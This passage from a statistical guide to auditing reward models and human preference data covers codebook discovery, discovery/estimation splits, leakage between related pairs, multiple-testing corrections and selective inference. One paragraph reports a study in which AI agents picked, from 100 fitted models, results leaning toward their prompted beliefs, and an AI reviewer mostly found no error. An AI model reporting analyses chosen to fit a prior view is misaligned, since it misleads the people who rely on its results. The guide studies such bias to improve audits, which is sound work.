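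The corrected lists also show that 47 out of 50 overstates how secure the findings are. All ten top features from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, counted as significant in the joint regression, but only seven features on that dataset's full list pass the corrected test, so at least three of the ten failed it. Those three may still be real, because the two tests differ in more than the correction.

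Testing only 32 features and using large datasets both shrink the largest false effect, though in the constructed example more data helps more. With 20,000 pairs, the largest false excess win rate was typically about 3.3 points for 200 unrelated features, and would still be about 2.6 for 32. With 100,000 pairs and 32 features, it would be about 1.2 points, or 2.3 on the scale that Movva and colleagues use.

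The two LMArena releases had 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering reduced the total. With that much data, selection could have changed effects like −31 or +19 points only slightly, so the defence of using the same pairs twice is convincing for them. It is much weaker for small effects such as the +3 for jokes on Reddit. An auditor who only wants to know the few strongest preferences in a large dataset can use the same pairs twice with little harm, but one who wants a reliable list of small biases needs separate data.

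A shorter list of features may still have been selected from just as many candidates. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* also applies sparse autoencoders to response embeddings, then selects the concepts that predict preferences. It reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the signal.

### Asking a language model to explain labeled pairs

Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al., 2025) uses the labels from the start. As Movva and colleagues describe it, the method shows a language model individual preference pairs and asks it to propose principles that might explain the choices. It then clusters similar principles, has a language model annotate which response fits each principle better, and ranks the principles using these annotations. The output is a short list of principles in ordinary language.

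Labels affect how the principles are worded, which ones reach the final list, and how they are ordered, so the identification problem from the four-person experiment also applies here.

Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder method with Inverse Constitutional AI, using the ten best features from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of the autoencoder's were significant, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both sets into the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its principles remained significant, compared with four of the autoencoder's features.

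The comparison favours specific features over broad ones, because a feature counts only if it predicts something that the others on the list don't. Inverse Constitutional AI tends to produce broad principles, such as answering the question directly with specifics, that overlap with many others. It also missed some large effects, including the preference for headings and lists on LMArena. But neither method's list made the other's redundant, so an auditor could reasonably use both methods and combine the results.

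The significance counts for Inverse Constitutional AI need even more caution than those for the autoencoder. Movva and colleagues start with 32 features per dataset, so the number of candidates is known. A language model that explains one pair at a time can propose hundreds of principles before clustering, any of which could fit the labels by chance. An auditor who corrects for only the ten principles on the final list will correct far too little.

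### Training a rubric to match a reward model

Sodhi and colleagues want to describe what a reward model prefers, so they use its preferences as the target. Their method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), searches for a rubric, a written set of grading criteria. It gives the rubric to a language model that acts as a judge, and checks how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Each round has four steps:

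1. A language model writes a set of candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each rubric to training pairs, and the rubric gets a score for how well the judgements agree with the reward model.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the rubric-writing model so that high-scoring rubrics become more likely.
4. The method rewrites the prompt for the next round, using what worked and what didn't.

The score compares probabilities, not just which response wins. For each pair, ARGO calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reward model's probability and the judge's, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. If the reward model gives one response a 73% chance of being preferred, the divergence is 0.11 when the judge gives that response 50% and 0.46 when the judge gives it 27%. A rubric is therefore penalized little on pairs where the reward model gives both responses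 similar chances, and heavily when it contradicts one of the reward model's strong preferences.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two OpenAI reward models, one trained on preferences from a general population similar to ChatGPT users and the other on preferences from experts who knew the company's policies better. One of the best rubrics for the general population ranked relevance and concrete output above accuracy, and described concrete output as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed a preference for accepting the user's premise and answering confidently. The experts' rubric gave more weight to following instructions, factual accuracy and short refusals. The two populations also saw different prompts and responses, so the difference between the rubrics doesn't come from the people alone.

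The codebook itself may have overfit early in training. Early rubrics for the expert population had elaborate rules, such as a cap on the total score if a response invented a citation. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules and agreed better with the reward model on held-out pairs.

Held-out agreement guards against overfitting in the rubric as a whole, but not in each line. A rubric can predict preferences well even if some of its lines contribute nothing or state the opposite of the real preference, because the judge follows the others. An auditor who wants to report one line as a finding, such as the preference for accepting the user's premise, needs to test it separately. One option is to delete the line and measure whether agreement on new pairs falls. Also, if an auditor compares many rubrics on the held-out pairs and reports the best one's accuracy, that figure will be slightly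 too high.

For the general population, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached a held-out accuracy of about 76%, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on users' original labels. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in users' choices, which gives the rubric a clearer pattern to learn. This is likely, but the higher accuracy doesn't mean that rubrics trained on the reward model's labels describe people better. Elsewhere in the same work, accuracy means agreement with the reward model. If it means that here, the rubrics trained on users' labels were scored against labels they weren't trained on. If each set was instead scored on its own kind of label, the noise in users' choices would have limited the accuracy of the rubrics trained on them.

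Either way, a rubric trained on a reward model's labels is evidence about the reward model. Like the search by Wang and colleagues, ARGO uses the scores to form its hypotheses, so the auditor should test those hypotheses on fresh pairs.

### Looking for features inside a reward model

An auditor with access to a reward model's weights can look for features and test how they affect the score without using preference labels. The auditor can train a sparse autoencoder on the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a response. The autoencoder breaks these activations into features, and the auditor reads the texts that activate each one. The auditor can then ablate a feature (set it to zero) and run the rest of the network as usual to see how the score changes.

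*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a feature that was active when a response said "I don't know". In one test, this was the intended answer, but the reward model scored it lower than both a joke and a statement that Paris is the capital of France. Removing the feature raised the score of every response on which it was active. The feature didn't account for the whole gap between good and bad responses, because the reward model was also sensitive to details such as punctuation.

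Ablation gives direct evidence that something inside the network affects the score. It doesn't by itself show which property of the text is responsible, because the feature may also respond to things its description leaves out. For example, if removing the "I don't know" feature raises the score, the auditor still hasn't shown how the score would change if a response expressed the same uncertainty in other words.

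Preference labels still affect this kind of codebook indirectly, because they shaped the reward model's weights, which determine the activations the autoencoder learns from. This is not a problem when the auditor wants to explain the reward model's scores, because the audit should find whatever the model learned from its training data, including accidental patterns. But if the auditor uses the features to explain human labels on the pairs that trained the reward model, the features could seem to predict those labels better than they would predict new ones, because the model may have memorised some of them. The auditor should therefore estimate the features' effects on human labels using pairs the reward model never trained on.

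The number of features also matters more here. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that the score is a weighted sum of features. GPT-4o describes the features from texts in RM-Bench, a separate preference dataset. Feature 58353 covers structured, analytical content such as calculations and programming, and feature 60427 covers ethical themes such as privacy and respect. The numbering implies that the full list has more than 60,000 features.

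If 60,000 unrelated features each had 2,000 pairs, as in the constructed example, about 3,000 of them would be significant at p < 0.05. The largest false excess win rate would typically be about 4.9 points. The argument that a short list limits overfitting doesn't apply to a codebook of this size.

*SparseRM* uses the activations of an ordinary language model, Google's Gemma 2, and takes its feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website. Those descriptions already existed, so the preference labels in the new dataset can't have influenced them, but the labels still determine which features the method selects.

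| Method | What it reads to find features | What it outputs | How labels affect the codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Indian buffet process (Fong and Grimmer) | Texts and people's ratings of them | Yes-or-no features, each with typical words | Ratings shape the features in the training set; only words determine feature values in the test set |
| Autoencoder on embedding differences (Movva and colleagues) | Differences between the two responses' embeddings | 32 features with descriptions | Not at all; labels enter when the features are ranked and tested |
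| Inverse Constitutional AI | Preference pairs with labels | A ranked list of principles | Labels shape the wording, choice and order of the principles |
| ARGO (Sodhi and colleagues) | Preference pairs and a reward model's probabilities | A grading rubric | The reward model's labels shape the whole rubric |
| Autoencoder on a reward model's activations (*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*) | The reward model's internal activations | Internal features that the auditor can ablate | Indirectly, through the labels that trained the reward model |
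| Selection from existing features (*SparseRM*) | A language model's activations and preference labels | A short list of features with existing descriptions | Labels choose the features but don't affect their descriptions |

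## Splitting the data between discovery and estimation

To avoid finding and testing features on the same data, Egami and colleagues recommend dividing the data at random into two parts. They call these a training set and a test set. In an audit they are the discovery set and the estimation set. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the data before doing anything else with it, even preprocessing.
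2. Develop the codebook on the discovery set, with as many attempts as it takes.
3. Validate the codebook there, by reading responses and checking them against the descriptions. Then write down the final codebook, the descriptions, some example responses and the planned tests.
4. Apply the codebook to the estimation set once, and estimate the effects.
5. Check that the codebook fits the estimation set nearly as well as it fitted the discovery set, without changing it.

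They stress above all that the researcher must use the estimation set only once, and only for estimation. An auditor who improves the codebook after seeing the results has turned the estimation set into discovery data.

### What the estimation set estimates

For a feature that a text either has or lacks, Egami and colleagues use a difference in means:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{\sum_{i \in I} \mathbf{1}(Z_i = 1)\, Y_i}{\sum_{i \in I} \mathbf{1}(Z_i = 1)} - \frac{\sum_{i \in I} \mathbf{1}(Z_i = 0)\, Y_i}{\sum_{i \in I} \mathbf{1}(Z_i = 0)}, \qquad Z_i = g_J(T_i)$$

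Here g<sub>J</sub> is the codebook developed on the discovery set J, T<sub>i</sub> is a text in the estimation set I, and Y<sub>i</sub> is a person's response to it. The formula is the average response to texts with the feature minus the average response to texts without it.

To adapt this to preference data, the auditor keeps only the pairs in which exactly one response has the feature. Z<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that is response A and 0 if it is response B, and Y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if A wins. The estimate is a change in win rate, like the figures of Movva and colleagues, so it is about twice the excess win rate.

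Fixing g<sub>J</sub> before estimation solves the identification problem. A new estimation set would give a new estimate for the same feature, so it makes sense to ask whether the estimates are right on average and how widely they scatter. The researcher can still take the categories from texts, but only from those in the discovery set.

Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, prove a version of this for experiments in which the text is the outcome. Once the features are fixed, the estimates equal the true differences on average, and in large samples they follow a normal distribution. The researcher can find the features by any method that doesn't use the held-out data. Each false feature therefore has only the usual 5% chance of passing on the held-out data, however many codebooks an auditor tried.

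### How much data to put on each side

An even split of the constructed example puts 10,000 pairs in each half. Each feature then has about 1,000 informative pairs per half, meaning pairs in which exactly one response has the feature. The standard error of an excess win rate rises from 1.1 points to about 1.6. The auditor ranks the 200 features on the discovery half and selects the ten with the largest effects to measure again on the estimation half. If no feature has a real effect, these ten effects will average about 3.7 points in absolute size in the discovery half, and the largest will typically be about 4.6. In the estimation half, their signed effects will average about zero.

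A Bonferroni correction for ten tests requires a p-value below 0.005, or 2.81 standard errors. An estimate therefore has to exceed about 4.4 points in either direction, so a feature has to win at least 545 of the 1,000 pairs or no more than 455. This threshold is only slightly stricter than the 4.1 points needed to test all 200 features on all the data, and it stays valid even if the auditor rewrote the codebooks many times during discovery.

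Egami and colleagues suggest an even split by default. More data for discovery allows a more complicated codebook or more exact coding rules, and more data for estimation gives more precise effects. In the constructed example, suppose one feature has a true excess win rate of 5 points, the other 199 have none, and the auditor again carries ten forward:

| Discovery / estimation (constructed example) | Chance the real feature is among the ten | Excess needed to pass | Chance it passes if carried forward | Chance of both |
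|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 90% | 29% | 3.3 points | 92% | 27% |
| 50% / 50% | 88% | 4.4 points | 64% | 57% |
| 90% / 10% | 99% | 9.9 points | 8% | 8% |

The auditor usually never tests the real feature when the discovery set is small, and can't confirm it when the estimation set is small. The even split does best of the three here, but the best split depends on the size of the dataset and the effects, and the auditor doesn't know the features or their effects when choosing it.

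The estimation set should represent the population that the auditor wants to draw conclusions about, but the discovery set can include other texts, as long as they are similar enough to help find useful features. Auditors can also stratify the split, for example so that each set has the same share of coding questions.

### A 10/90 split: complaints about financial companies

Egami and colleagues used a 10/90 split to study complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes complaints on to companies and records whether each company responds on time. To learn which features of a complaint affect the chance of a timely response, they put 10% of the complaints in the discovery set and ran the supervised Indian buffet process on the texts and outcomes there, searching extensively over the number of features. They then used the fitted model to code the features of the remaining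 90% and estimated the effects by regression.

The codebook had five features. Companies were more likely to respond on time to complaints about mortgages, credit reports, or credit cards and accounts. They were less likely to when the consumer recounted what had happened, with words such as "called", "told" and "hung", or gave detailed documentation. Egami and colleagues suggest that companies can settle the first group by looking up a policy, while the others need individual attention.

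The paper justifies its 10/90 split by citing a large sample of about 11,000, but elsewhere gives a total of 113,424 complaints. Since 10% of 113,424 is 11,342, the smaller figure is probably the size of the discovery set. The estimation set would then have about 102,000 complaints. If the total were 11,000, the estimation set would have about 9,900, and the standard errors would be roughly three times as large. The larger total also makes the split easier to defend, because the discovery set alone would be bigger than either half of the constructed example.

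The 2018 preprint by Egami and colleagues reports the same number of complaints and the same split, but eight features instead of five. Both versions include a feature for detailed complaints, with typical words in common such as "request" and "letter". Detail made a timely response more likely in the preprint but less likely in the published paper.

Neither version explains the reversal. One possible reason is that the regression estimates each effect while holding the codebook's other features fixed, and those features had changed. For example, the preprint had separate features for debt collection and for threats about credit reports, and the published version did not. Splitting the data makes each estimate valid for its own codebook, but it doesn't guarantee that another discovery run would produce the same codebook. Egami and colleagues accept this and compare it to two research teams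 noticing different things in the same data. This gives auditors a good reason to publish the codebook with the result, since "detailed complaints" could mean either of two features with opposite effects.

### Keeping related pairs on the same side

A random split of preference pairs keeps discovery separate from estimation only if the pairs are independent. Pairs often share a prompt, a response or an annotator, so the auditor should first group related pairs and then assign each group entirely to discovery or estimation.

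Pairs from the same prompt are the clearest case. In the part of Community Alignment that Verhoeven and colleagues analysed, annotators chose the best of four responses at each of about 45,800 turns, which gave about 137,000 pairs. The three pairs from each turn share the same winning response, so a random 50/50 split by pair would put that response on both sides for three quarters of the turns. Later turns in a conversation also repeat the earlier ones as context, so keeping whole conversations on one side of the split is safer.

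*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how large the error can be. Kirin trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to tell which of two responses people had preferred in HH-RLHF. In the first version of the work, one probe was 84.5% accurate. Each pair of responses had supplied two rows of data, a difference and its negative, and for many pairs the two rows were on opposite sides of the split. After Kirin split the data by pair and corrected the other errors, the probe's accuracy was 61.5%.

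Leakage can also lower a score. A second probe, which judged one response at a time, scored 21.75%, compared with 50% for guessing. For 74% of the test responses, the other response in the pair was in the training data with the opposite label. The probe had learned to recognise the shared conversation, so it tended to give the test response its partner's label. The first version had presented this result as a finding about how the model represents preference. When both responses in each pair were kept on the same side of the split, the probe scored 54.9%. Kirin recommends counting the pairs that cross the split and accepting the split only if the count is zero. An auditor can run the same count for prompts, conversations and annotators.

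Near-duplicates are harder to find because they have no shared identifier. If two responses are nearly identical, a reward model will usually give them nearly identical scores, so the one in the estimation set adds little independent evidence. Developers already have several ways to search for overlap between training and evaluation data:

- *BridgeAlign* (2026), which introduces a synthetic preference dataset, looks for shared sequences of 13 tokens. It also uses a fast approximate method to find texts with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7, meaning that the elements two texts share make up at least 70% of all the distinct elements in either.
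- *RouteLLM* (2024), which uses preference data to choose a language model for each query, compares embeddings and treats a similarity of 0.95 or more as contamination.

The two responses in the wine-stain pair have 15 distinct words between them and share 7, so their word-level Jaccard similarity is 0.47 and the 0.7 threshold would not link them. Matching 13-word sequences would never link the shorter response to anything, because it has only 9 words.

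These thresholds come from searches for benchmark contamination, and an auditor shouldn't apply them to responses without thought. Thousands of responses may consist of the same stock refusal. If the auditor linked every pair containing it, all of those refusals would end up on one side of the split, and the other side might have too few to study. A reasonable compromise is to link pairs that share a prompt or a long passage and ignore short stock phrases.

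When an auditor finds overlap after splitting, deleting the overlapping examples from the discovery set is usually better because it keeps the estimation set representative. *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024), which examines duplicate social media posts, takes a similar approach by removing matching posts from the training set and leaving the test set unchanged. RouteLLM's developers instead discarded the contaminated evaluation examples.

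Whether to keep all of an annotator's pairs in the same half depends on the claim. Suppose, as a variation on the constructed example, that one annotator supplied 200 of the 2,000 informative pairs for lists and always chose the list, while everyone else was indifferent. Lists would have an excess win rate of 5 points. A random split by pair would put about 100 of this annotator's pairs in each half, so both halves would show about +5 and the effect would seem to replicate. If the auditor split by annotator, one half would show about +10 and the other about zero.

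The auditor should therefore split by annotator when making a claim about people in general. If the claim is only about how these particular annotators would judge new responses, the same annotators can appear on both sides. Even when the labels come from the reward model instead of the annotators, pairs from one person may still resemble each other in ways that are hard to see. In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education. They found no difference in these annotators' English or in the topics they discussed. The biggest difference was that nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. As with the language models' styles in PRISM, the reward models must have picked up some trace of the recruitment wave from the data.

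### What to set aside before training begins

An auditor who trains an autoencoder has to hold out some pairs, even though the autoencoder doesn't use the labels. Step 5 needs responses that the autoencoder has never seen, because the auditor can't otherwise tell whether the codebook works on new text.

Tuning can also reintroduce the labels. Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the autoencoder of Movva and colleagues for PRISM and Community Alignment. They had difficulty reproducing the published features, whichever embeddings or settings they used, and many of their own features had nearly identical descriptions. To get more distinctive features, they also trained the autoencoder to predict how well reward models had judged each pair when it was in the training data and when it wasn't. In addition, they always subtracted the rejected response from the preferred one. Both choices suited their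 study of memorisation, but they made a method that had worked without labels depend on them. An auditor who had held out the estimation set beforehand could make the same changes without biasing the estimates.

The auditor should also keep the reward model's own training pairs out of the estimation set. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models relied more on simple rules, such as preferring longer or more compliant responses, when judging unseen pairs. In their analysis of PRISM, length and complexity contributed more than twice as much to the models' performance on unseen pairs as on training pairs. The models tended to memorise training pairs that were exceptions to these rules, such as those in which the annotator preferred a very short response.

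An audit on training pairs could therefore make a reward model look less biased than it is. Suppose people are indifferent to a feature but the reward model favours it by 10 points on new pairs. If the model has memorised the human choice in half of its training pairs, its excess win rate will be 0 in that half and 10 points in the rest. An auditor using all the training pairs would then report a bias of 5 points, half the true figure.

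Reward models in practical use may memorise less than the one Verhoeven and colleagues trained. Partly to make memorisation visible, they trained a small model, with one billion parameters, for three passes through the data, although its accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one. But a model with three billion parameters memorised slightly more, so using a larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem.

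Published benchmarks may not count as new data either. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which trained reward models on 80,000 public preference pairs, reports that 5,402 of its training prompts overlapped with RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Models retrained without most of the overlap scored higher, so contamination doesn't always raise scores. Lambert lists further cases, including an overlap between the UltraFeedback preference dataset and a test of truthfulness.

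If the training data are secret, the auditor can write new prompts, generate responses and have the reward model score them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses unseen human prompts for a similar reason. The discovery set can still include training pairs, because a feature that matters only in memorised pairs should show no effect in the new ones.

### Using a third portion to allow one revision

Step 5 can reveal a problem that the auditor isn't allowed to fix. For example, the rule for waiting times might also count opening hours, which hardly appeared in the discovery set. When Egami and colleagues found that some descriptions from an experiment on immigration didn't fit the test set, they ran a new experiment. An auditor who won't be able to collect more data can set aside a third portion of the data at the start.

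In the constructed example, the auditor could use 10,000 pairs for discovery and keep two reserves of 5,000. The auditor opens the first reserve without its labels and checks the codebook on the responses. There are then two possibilities:

- If the codebook fits, the auditor opens the labels in both reserves and combines them. Each feature has about 1,000 informative pairs, and the threshold for ten tests is 4.4 points, the same as before.
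- If it doesn't fit, the auditor revises the codebook, treats the first reserve as discovery data, and estimates the effects on the second. Each feature then has about 500 informative pairs, and the threshold rises to 6.3 points.

The auditor has to make this decision before seeing the labels. If the auditor combined the reserves when the effects looked strong and revised the codebook when they looked weak, chance would again influence which estimates got reported. After one revision, only the second reserve is unused, so the auditor can't revise again.

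Modarressi and colleagues propose a similar arrangement in which a third party keeps the held-out data until the analyst, who can explore the rest freely, has registered the features to test. They prefer this to planning the whole analysis in advance because a language model may give different answers when rerun, and because people need to discard features that are real but uninteresting. The third party can also release the held-out texts first and the group assignments later.

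### Testing differences that a language model proposed

Modarressi and colleagues tried their method on 200 abstracts of econometrics papers. One team member sorted the abstracts by whether they matched that person's own research interests. The abstracts might have been in the training data of the language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but this grouping could not have been. The team then divided the set of abstracts in half.

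They first checked that there was a difference to describe. After reading the first half with its groups, Gemini assigned 86% of the held-out abstracts to the right group, compared with 71% for always guessing the larger one. In a separate session, Gemini read the first half again and proposed five themes, each with a scale from 0 to 3. Another member of the team scored the held-out abstracts on these scales without the group assignments. Dividing each difference by its standard error, calculated from the published figures, gives the last column:

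| Theme proposed by Gemini | Average score, matching abstracts | Average score, other abstracts | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effects | 1.45 | 0.24 | +5.2 |
| New methods | 2.10 | 1.72 | +2.4 |
| Microeconomic context | 0.55 | 0.89 | −1.7 |
| Financial markets and time series | 0.34 | 0.73 | −2.1 |
| Networks and auctions | 0.34 | 0.38 | −0.2 |

Modarressi and colleagues count the first four as statistically significant, but by these figures only three are, because the estimate for the microeconomic theme is less than the usual 1.96 standard errors from zero. That estimate also has the wrong sign, since Gemini had described the matching abstracts as the more microeconomic group. A Bonferroni correction for five tests would raise the threshold to about 2.6 standard errors, and only the causal-effects theme would pass.

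The held-out half had only 100 abstracts, 29 of them in the matching group, so a theme that failed the test could still reflect a real difference. Gemini also scored both halves, and the differences tended to be slightly larger in the half it had used to propose the themes, which Modarressi and colleagues attribute to slight overfitting.

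## What to do when there is too little data to split

Splitting the data leaves less of it for each step. Egami and colleagues call this loss of efficiency the biggest concern about splitting. With a small dataset, an auditor may do better by testing every feature on all the data, or by choosing a method that uses the same pairs for both discovery and estimation.

### What splitting costs

Suppose one of the 200 features in the constructed example has a true excess win rate of 5 points. The auditor could test all 200 features on all 20,000 pairs with a Bonferroni correction, or split the pairs in half, pick the ten features with the largest effects in one half, and test only those on the other.

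| Constructed example | Test all 200 on all the data | Split in half, test the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Informative pairs per feature in the test | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard error | 1.12 points | 1.58 points |
| True effect, in standard errors | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| Threshold, in standard errors | 3.66 (p < 0.05/200) | 2.81 (p < 0.05/10) |
| Effect minus threshold | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Chance of passing the test | 79% | 64% |
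| Chance of reaching the test | 100% | 88% |
| Chance of detection | 79% | 56% |

Estimates are normally distributed around the true effect, so the chance of passing is the area under the standard normal curve below 0.81 or 0.35. Carrying only ten features forward lowers the threshold, but halving the data lowers the effect, measured in standard errors, by more.

Testing every feature is still more likely to detect this one when the list is longer. With 60,000 features, it would succeed about 32% of the time, compared with about 17% for splitting. The advantage of splitting is that the auditor can analyze the discovery half in any way.

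An auditor who tests everything can't freely use the labels to choose the features or adjust the codebooks. Doing so makes a threshold of 0.05/200 too lenient, because the correction must also count the discarded versions. An auditor who tried ten versions of each codebook could divide 0.05 by 2,000 instead and still detect the real feature about 60% of the time, but only with a complete record of the versions. Testing everything therefore suits a codebook learned without labels, like the autoencoder of Movva and colleagues, but not principles that a language model wrote after reading labeled pairs.

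### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction works because the chance of making at least one of several errors is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If each of two hundred tests has a 0.00025 chance of a false positive, the chance of any false positive is at most 0.05. This limit holds however strongly the features are correlated.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, allows some false discoveries but limits their expected share. The auditor sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is below k × 0.05/200. The auditor then reports the features with the k smallest p-values. The limit for the smallest p-value is 0.00025, the same as the Bonferroni limit, but the limit for the tenth smallest is 0.0025. On average, at most 5% of the reported features will be false. The standard guarantee requires the tests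 to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence.

If ten of the 200 features had a true excess of 5 points, Bonferroni would find about eight of them and Benjamini–Hochberg about nine. The average number of false features would rise from about 0.05 with Bonferroni to about 0.5 with Benjamini–Hochberg. With only one real feature, the two methods would give nearly the same result.

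A Bonferroni correction can also leave an auditor too confident about the size of the top feature's effect when that feature is the wrong one. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated picking the top candidate from a set in which only one had a real effect. Bonferroni-corrected 90% confidence intervals contained the selected candidate's true effect 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate was selected.

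Both corrections depend on the number of tests, and they don't account for hypotheses that an analyst or a language model considered and dropped. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents each fit 100 statistical models and choose one to report. Agents prompted with opposite beliefs about immigration reached conclusions that leaned towards those beliefs, even when the researchers had used randomization to remove the link between immigration and attitudes to welfare from the data. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of 160 reports on four topics. In a sample of 40 reports, most of the human reviewers agreed with the AI reviewer on 31. A reader who saw only the chosen model would correct for one test instead of 100.

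Miao and colleagues could trace the search because their agents logged every model. A language model that reads labeled pairs and returns ten principles leaves no such record and gives no count of the principles it might have returned if the labels had been different.

Even a full log of analyses overstates the number of independent ones if many are nearly the same. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) therefore uses an effective number of independent analyses, m. If each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>m</sup>, which passes one half at m = 14. To guard against picking the best of many analyses, Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend statistical correction and preregistration (committing to an analysis in advance). They argue that no correction repairs a circular analysis, which needs independent data instead.

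### Cross-fitting and repeated splits

Cross-fitting lets every pair contribute to both discovery and estimation. With five folds, the auditor discovers features on 16,000 pairs and estimates their effects on the other 4,000. The auditor does this five times, so that each pair is in the estimation set once, and averages the results.

Fava (2025) calculates in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* that, for large samples, a single even split doubles the variance of the estimate compared with using all the data. Averaging over ten random even splits reduces the variance to 1.1 times its full-data level, and cross-fitting reduces it to the full-data level. In the constructed example, cross-fitting would bring the standard error from 1.6 points back to 1.1.

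This result assumes that the procedure's output converges on one answer as the data grow. Predictive models often converge, but a search for features may not. If none of the 200 features had a real effect, chance would determine the top feature in each fold, no matter how many pairs the auditor had.

*Data-adaptive statistics for multiple hypothesis testing in high-dimensional settings* (2017) uses the other folds to choose what to measure in each fold, then averages the results. The average measures how well the procedure does, but if the procedure picks "gives a waiting time" for one fold and "opens warmly" for another, the average doesn't describe any single feature.

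An auditor who wants to report individual features has to match them across folds. One way is to apply the codebooks for two features to the same responses and treat the features as one if the labels nearly always agree. The auditor should do this before seeing any effects, because matching features by the similarity of their estimates would reintroduce overfitting. A feature found in only two of the five folds also loses the advantage over an even split, because its estimate uses about 800 informative pairs instead of 1,000.

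Cross-fitting also requires automated discovery, because a person who has read the labeled pairs in one half can't forget them before searching the other half for features to test on the first half.

Splitting the data repeatedly makes the result depend less on the luck of any one split. *Two-Sample Testing in High-Dimensional Models* (2012) borrows the phrase "p-value lottery" for results that depend on an arbitrary split, and combines p-values from many splits to avoid this. Fava notes that such combinations are usually conservative because they have to hold in the worst case. *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023) warns that the randomness left by splitting is often large enough to affect how people interpret a result, and that a researcher could keep re-splitting until they get an estimate they like. It proposes adding splits until this randomness is small. An auditor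 who uses only one split should at least fix the random seed in advance.

### Selective inference

Selective inference uses all the data both to choose a feature and to test it, but adjusts the test to account for the choice. The adjusted test calculates how often chance would produce an estimate this large given that this feature ranked first, rather than how often it would do so overall.

For the constructed example, if the estimates are independent and roughly normal, the calculation is short. Once the auditor knows that the top feature beat the runner-up, only the distance beyond the runner-up is still informative. The corrected p-value is

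$$p_{\text{selective}} = \frac{p_{\text{top}}}{p_{\text{runner-up}}}$$

Suppose the top feature has an estimated excess of 5.0 points and an ordinary p-value of 0.000008. If the runner-up has an estimated excess of 3.3 points and a p-value of 0.003, the top feature's corrected p-value is about 0.002, and it easily passes the selective test. If the runner-up's excess is 4.8 points instead, the corrected p-value is about 0.44. Both features would then pass a Bonferroni test of all 200, but the top feature would fail the selective test because the two estimates are so close.

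Confidence intervals have the same weakness. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the intervals become extremely wide when the selection was close, and cite a proof that their expected width is infinite. Adding a little random noise during selection largely fixes this, but the auditor then needs a new calculation for each selection rule.

Data carving is a compromise that selects on one part of the data, as in a split, but tests on all of it while correcting for the selection. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) gives an example with two observations, in which the analyst proceeds only if the first is above 3. When the true mean is far above 3, the first observation almost always passes, so selecting on it uses up little of its information. A split still leaves that observation out of the test, which makes the confidence interval about 41% longer than necessary.

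For most audits, the bigger obstacle to selective inference is that the auditor has to write the selection rule down mathematically. This is possible for "take the largest of 200 estimates" but not for "read some pairs, ask a language model for ideas and keep the promising ones". A data split easily handles this kind of unrecorded exploration, but Neufeld and colleagues say that selective inference is unlikely to suit it.

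### Data thinning

Data thinning divides every observation into independent parts, whereas a split assigns each whole observation to one side. Suppose ten people vote on one response pair and seven choose response A. The auditor can randomly assign five votes to discovery and the other five to estimation. If the voters decided independently and each had the same probability of choosing A, the two sets of votes are independent. Thinning needs only the vote counts, so it works even if the dataset doesn't record who voted for what.

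Data thinning doesn't work for a single yes-or-no label. Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics*, prove that no function can thin one. For example, if two independent parts each vary, their sum can take at least three values, but a label has only two. Neufeld and colleagues mention a related method, data fission, that works on binary data by allowing the two parts to depend on each other. This dependence makes the analysis much harder, and standard software can't do it.

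Thinned votes also support a narrower claim than a split does, because the same pairs are on both sides. Thinning can show that new voters would judge these pairs the same way, but not that the feature matters in new pairs. A feature may happen to occur in the better responses in this sample, and both sets of votes will then favor it. In a variation on the constructed example where 90% of people would prefer the same response in each pair, the choice of pairs alone would give a standard error of about 0.9 points, compared with a total of 1.1 for a single vote per pair.

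Thinning offers nothing for a reward model's own labels, because its scores don't normally vary and there are no repeated votes to divide.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a holdout set that an analyst can consult repeatedly, unlike an ordinary estimation set. The analyst works freely on a training set but can reach the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. Each query is a rule that gives every data point a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm then follows these steps:

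1. Calculate the query's average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, return the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout average with noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

When the training and holdout averages are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. When they differ, the noise hides how much any one data point contributed to the holdout average. Either way, the analyst learns too little about the holdout set to overfit to it.

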